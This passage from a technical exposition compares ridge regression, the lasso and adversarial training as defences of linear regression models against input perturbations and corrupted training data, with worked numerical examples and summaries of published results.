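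For example, let one true coefficient be 1 and the other 9,999 be 0.001. Every feature has variance 1, and the attacker can change each one by up to 0.1. The small coefficients add 0.01 to the variance of the outcome but 10 to ‖β‖₁. Without noise, the best ridge fit has an error of 0.97 under attack, while a model that keeps only the large coefficient has an error of 0.036. The lasso finds nearly this model with a small penalty because it subtracts the same amount from every coefficient, which removes the small ones first.

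The same pattern appeared when Ribeiro and Schön fitted models to 100 simulated samples whose features were noisy mixtures of a few hidden variables. They scaled the features so that adding more of them did not change the length of a typical input. With ridge regression, ‖β‖₁ kept growing with the number of features at every penalty they tried, while with the lasso it fell to zero once there were enough features. Under attacks of 0.01 per feature, the lasso's error did not keep growing indefinitely.

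With more features than samples, even a vanishing ridge penalty protects against changes of limited length, because it leads to the shortest β that fits the data exactly. For uncorrelated features of variance 1, Ribeiro and Schön give a formula for the length of this β and find in simulations that ‖β‖₁ is about 0.8√k times ‖β‖₂. The table uses both results for 100 samples, true coefficients of length 1 and noise of variance 1.

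| Features | ‖β‖₂ | ‖β‖₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.22 | about 14 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | about 12 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | about 11 |

Adding features makes the model steadily safer against changes of a fixed Euclidean length, but barely safer against changes of a fixed size in every feature.

Ridge regression can also fail when the attacker can change some features more than others. In one version of a two-feature example from Scetbon and Dohmatob, the attacker can change the first feature by up to 10 and the second by up to 0.1. The true coefficients are (0.1, 1) and both features have variance 1. The best multiple of the true coefficients has an error under attack of 0.91, while dropping the first feature reduces it to 0.036. Dividing each feature by the attacker's limit for that feature before fitting solves this problem, as it did for averaged errors of unequal size.

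For a general norm, Scetbon and Dohmatob minimise the simpler a + b instead of the exact expression a² + 1.6ab + b². Since (a + b)² is between 1 and 1.1124 times the exact expression, the resulting model is within about 11% of the best defence, apart from the error in estimating Σ and β₀. For changes of limited length, a + b is the square-root ridge objective divided by √n, with ρ = ε√n. The worst-case fit over the ellipsoidal set is therefore also nearly the best defence against test-time attacks, given enough normally distributed data. For per-feature limits and uncorrelated features, minimising a + b moves each coefficient towards zero by an amount that is larger for features with less variance, and sets coefficients smaller than that amount to zero.

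### Adversarial training

Adversarial training fits the model to training inputs that are each perturbed in the worst way within a given size. By the formula for a single input, it minimises

Σᵢ(|rᵢ| + ε‖β‖\*)²

With a limit on each feature, this is the worst case over the box. With a limit on the length of each row's perturbation, it expands to

‖r‖₂² + 2ε‖β‖₂‖r‖₁ + nε²‖β‖₂²

The first and third terms form a ridge objective with λ = nε². In the running example, with β = (3, 4), r = (1, −2, 2) and ε = 0.1, the three terms are 9, 5 and 0.75, so the ridge objective omits the middle term, 5.

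An algebraic identity makes the comparison with ridge regression more precise. For positive a and b, (a + b)² is the smallest value of a²/η + b²/(1 − η) over η between 0 and 1, and the minimum is at η = a/(a + b). Applying this to every sample turns adversarial training into a ridge regression with weighted samples. If no residual is zero, the weights and the penalty at the solution are

weight of sample i = 1 + ε‖β‖₂/|rᵢ|, and λ = nε² + ε‖r‖₁/‖β‖₂

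One can therefore alternate between updating the weights and solving a weighted ridge problem. In *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) propose such iterative ridge regression solvers because general convex solvers are slow on large problems.

Between the two ends of the path, adversarial training differs from ridge regression because it gives the most extra weight to samples that already fit well. Take the earlier three samples with features (1, 1), (0, 1) and (−1, 1) and outcomes 5, −1 and −1, for which least squares gives (3, 1). The columns are orthogonal, so every ridge penalty shrinks both coefficients. Adversarial training with ε = 0.1 gives about (2.77, 1.04). Its sample weights are about 1.25, 1.15 and 1.41, and they raise the second coefficient above its least-squares value. The effect is small, because replacing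 1.04 with 1 raises the adversarial objective by less than 0.1%.

The extra weights have no effect if Xᵀs = 0, where s is the vector of residual signs. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that adversarial training then has the same solution as minimising the squared error plus an increasing function of ‖β‖\*. The result is a ridge fit if the attacker's changes are limited in length, and a lasso fit if they are limited per feature. The condition holds, for instance, when the features are centred, the outcomes are positive and the coefficients are small enough that every prediction stays below its outcome.

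They also argue that Xᵀs/n vanishes in large samples if the features are distributed symmetrically around zero. The argument overlooks that shrinking β leaves part of the signal in the residuals, so their signs depend on the features. For normally distributed features, the conclusion survives because Xᵀs becomes proportional to Xᵀr. The fit is still a ridge fit, but the penalty is smaller:

λ ≈ n(ε² + 0.8εa/‖β‖₂)/(1 + 0.8ε‖β‖₂/a)

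where a is again the root mean squared error. In the example with 1000 samples and ten coefficients of 1, ε = 0.1 gives λ of about 29, which shrinks the coefficients by 2.8%. The ridge penalty nε² would be 10.

On the diabetes data, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the paths for per-feature adversarial training and the lasso were almost indistinguishable, even where their condition did not hold. The paths for length-limited adversarial training and ridge regression were also close until the adversarially trained coefficients collapsed to zero.

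Adversarial training has one practical advantage over the lasso. A good lasso penalty has to grow with the outcome noise, which is usually unknown, whereas ε does not. For per-feature training, Ribeiro and colleagues prove an error bound that holds once ε exceeds 3‖Xᵀz‖∞/‖z‖₁, where z is the vector of outcome noise. Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the threshold stays the same. They used a value of ε based on this formula, with random numbers in place of the unknown noise, to predict a trait of wheat from genetic markers, and it performed comparably with a cross-validated lasso. Xie and Huo (2024), in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, prove that when few true coefficients are non-zero, per-feature training reaches the best possible rate of prediction error up to a logarithmic factor.

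Adversarial training can improve predictions on clean test inputs because, like a ridge penalty, it reduces variance. Javanmard and colleagues computed the error on clean inputs exactly for large problems with normal features. Moderate adversarial training lowered this error when there were fewer samples than features. With ten samples per feature, the error hardly changed at first and then rose quickly as ε grew. With still more data, adversarial training approaches the best possible trade-off between error on clean inputs and error under attack, if the analyst chooses ε well. The best ε may differ from the size of the expected attack, as Ribeiro and colleagues also found in simulations.

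### Attacks on real data

Most recent experiments have used kernel ridge regression, which applies the ridge penalty to a nonlinear model. In this setting the penalty limits a norm of the fitted function, and the exact formula for the largest error no longer applies.

*Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) compares cross-validated kernel ridge with a kernel method that applies adversarial training to the transformed features. On a pollution dataset, both scored 0.38 without an attack, where higher is better. With input changes of length 0.1, kernel ridge scored 0.29 and the adversarial method 0.31. With changes of 0.1 in every feature, kernel ridge scored 0.15 (reported range 0.02 to 0.24) and the adversarial method 0.20 (0.09 to 0.28), so the ranges overlap widely. Training directly on inputs changed in this second way scored 0.16, so cross-validated kernel ridge was about as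 robust as a method designed for that attack.

Increasing the penalty does not reliably improve accuracy under attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) reports tests on four sets of small images, in which stronger penalties improved accuracy under larger attacks on images of clothing, Japanese characters and handwritten digits, but gave no consistent benefit on photographs of house numbers. No single penalty was best for all datasets and attack strengths.

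At the other extreme, a model with no penalty may fit its training data exactly. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds on the error under attack for all such models in nonparametric regression. Earlier work had mostly bounded the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of the fitted function, as a stand-in for robustness. For a linear model, this slope is ‖β‖\*, and together with the ordinary error it determines the error under attack for a given attack size.

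### An attacker who changes the training data

In all of these problems, the analyst chooses β first and the attacker responds. Javanmard and colleagues describe adversarial training as a game with this order of moves. But an attacker who corrupts the training data moves first, and the analyst then fits β to the corrupted data.

The worst-case fit still gives a guarantee if the attacker changes only the features, by a matrix whose root sum of squares is at most ρ. The true table X₀ is then in the ellipsoidal set around the recorded table X. If β̂ is the worst-case fit to X, then for any other β

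‖y − X₀β̂‖₂ ≤ ‖y − Xβ̂‖₂ + ρ‖β̂‖₂ ≤ ‖y − Xβ‖₂ + ρ‖β‖₂ ≤ ‖y − X₀β‖₂ + 2ρ‖β‖₂

On the true table, β̂ is therefore at most 2ρ‖β‖₂ worse than any other β. This bound doesn't cover wrong outcomes or invented rows, and it requires a limit on the damage to be set in advance. A ridge fit with a fixed λ has a weaker guarantee, because its matching ρ is λ‖β‖₂/‖r‖₂, which depends on the corrupted data. An attacker who makes the residuals larger without changing β much reduces ρ, so the guarantee covers less corruption.

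A single wrong outcome can ruin a ridge fit. Ridge coefficients are a linear function of y, so an error of size t in one outcome shifts them by an amount proportional to t. The length of the shift is at most |t|/(2√λ), by the same argument that bounds ‖β‖₂. The penalty reduces the shift, but the shift still grows without limit as t grows.

In the earlier example with x = (1, 2, 2) and y = (1, 2, 3), suppose someone enters the last outcome as 30.

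| Fit | Coefficient, correct data | Coefficient, last outcome 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.22 | 7.22 |
| Ridge, λ = 2 | 1 | 5.91 |
| Worst-case, ρ = 1 | 1.13 | 4.76 |
| Worst-case, ρ = 2.2 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Least absolute residuals | 1 | 1 |

Bringing the ridge coefficient back down to 1.22 would take a λ of about 44, which would shrink the coefficient on correct data to 0.21. The worst-case fit differs because its matching λ grows with the residuals. With ρ = 1, λ grows too little to stop the outlier from pulling the fit towards it. With ρ = 2.2, the outlier raises λ so much that the coefficient is zero, so the attacker still succeeds. Minimising the sum of absolute residuals leaves the coefficient unchanged, since moving an outcome further away on the same side of the line doesn't change its pull on the fit.

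A wrong feature value can instead make the coefficient too small. If someone records the last x as 200 rather than 2, least squares gives a coefficient of 0.015, and a ridge penalty can only shrink it further.

### Changing one ordinary sample

Ridge regression is much better at withstanding small changes in the data. Let β₋ᵢ be the ridge fit without sample i and X₋ᵢ the table without its row. Subtracting the ridge equations for the two fits gives

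β − β₋ᵢ = (X₋ᵢᵀX₋ᵢ + λI)⁻¹xᵢrᵢ

The matrix in brackets has no eigenvalue below λ, so removing a sample moves the coefficients by at most ‖xᵢ‖₂|rᵢ|/λ. As long as the inputs and residuals are of limited size, no single sample can change the coefficients much, a property called algorithmic stability. The outlier above does not contradict this, because its residual was huge.

The lasso fit can change abruptly when one sample changes slightly. Suppose there are 100 samples and two features. In 99 samples, both features and the outcome are all 1 or all −1. In the last sample, the outcome is 1 and the features are (1, 0.9). With a penalty of 20‖β‖₁ on the sum of squared residuals, the lasso gives coefficients (0.9, 0). Swapping the last sample's features to (0.9, 1) changes them to (0, 0.9). The two features are nearly identical, so the lasso gives all the weight to whichever fits the outcome slightly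 better. Ridge regression with λ = 10 gives about (0.477, 0.476), and the swap exchanges the two coefficients.

Xu and colleagues prove that this conflict is general, and that no algorithm that encourages sparse coefficients can be stable. The better penalty therefore depends on the kind of attack. In this example, the ridge fit is safer against changes of limited length because its ‖β‖₂ is smaller (0.67 against 0.90). The lasso is slightly safer against changes to every feature because its ‖β‖₁ is smaller (0.90 against 0.95). However, one altered training sample can move the lasso's entire weight from one feature to the other.
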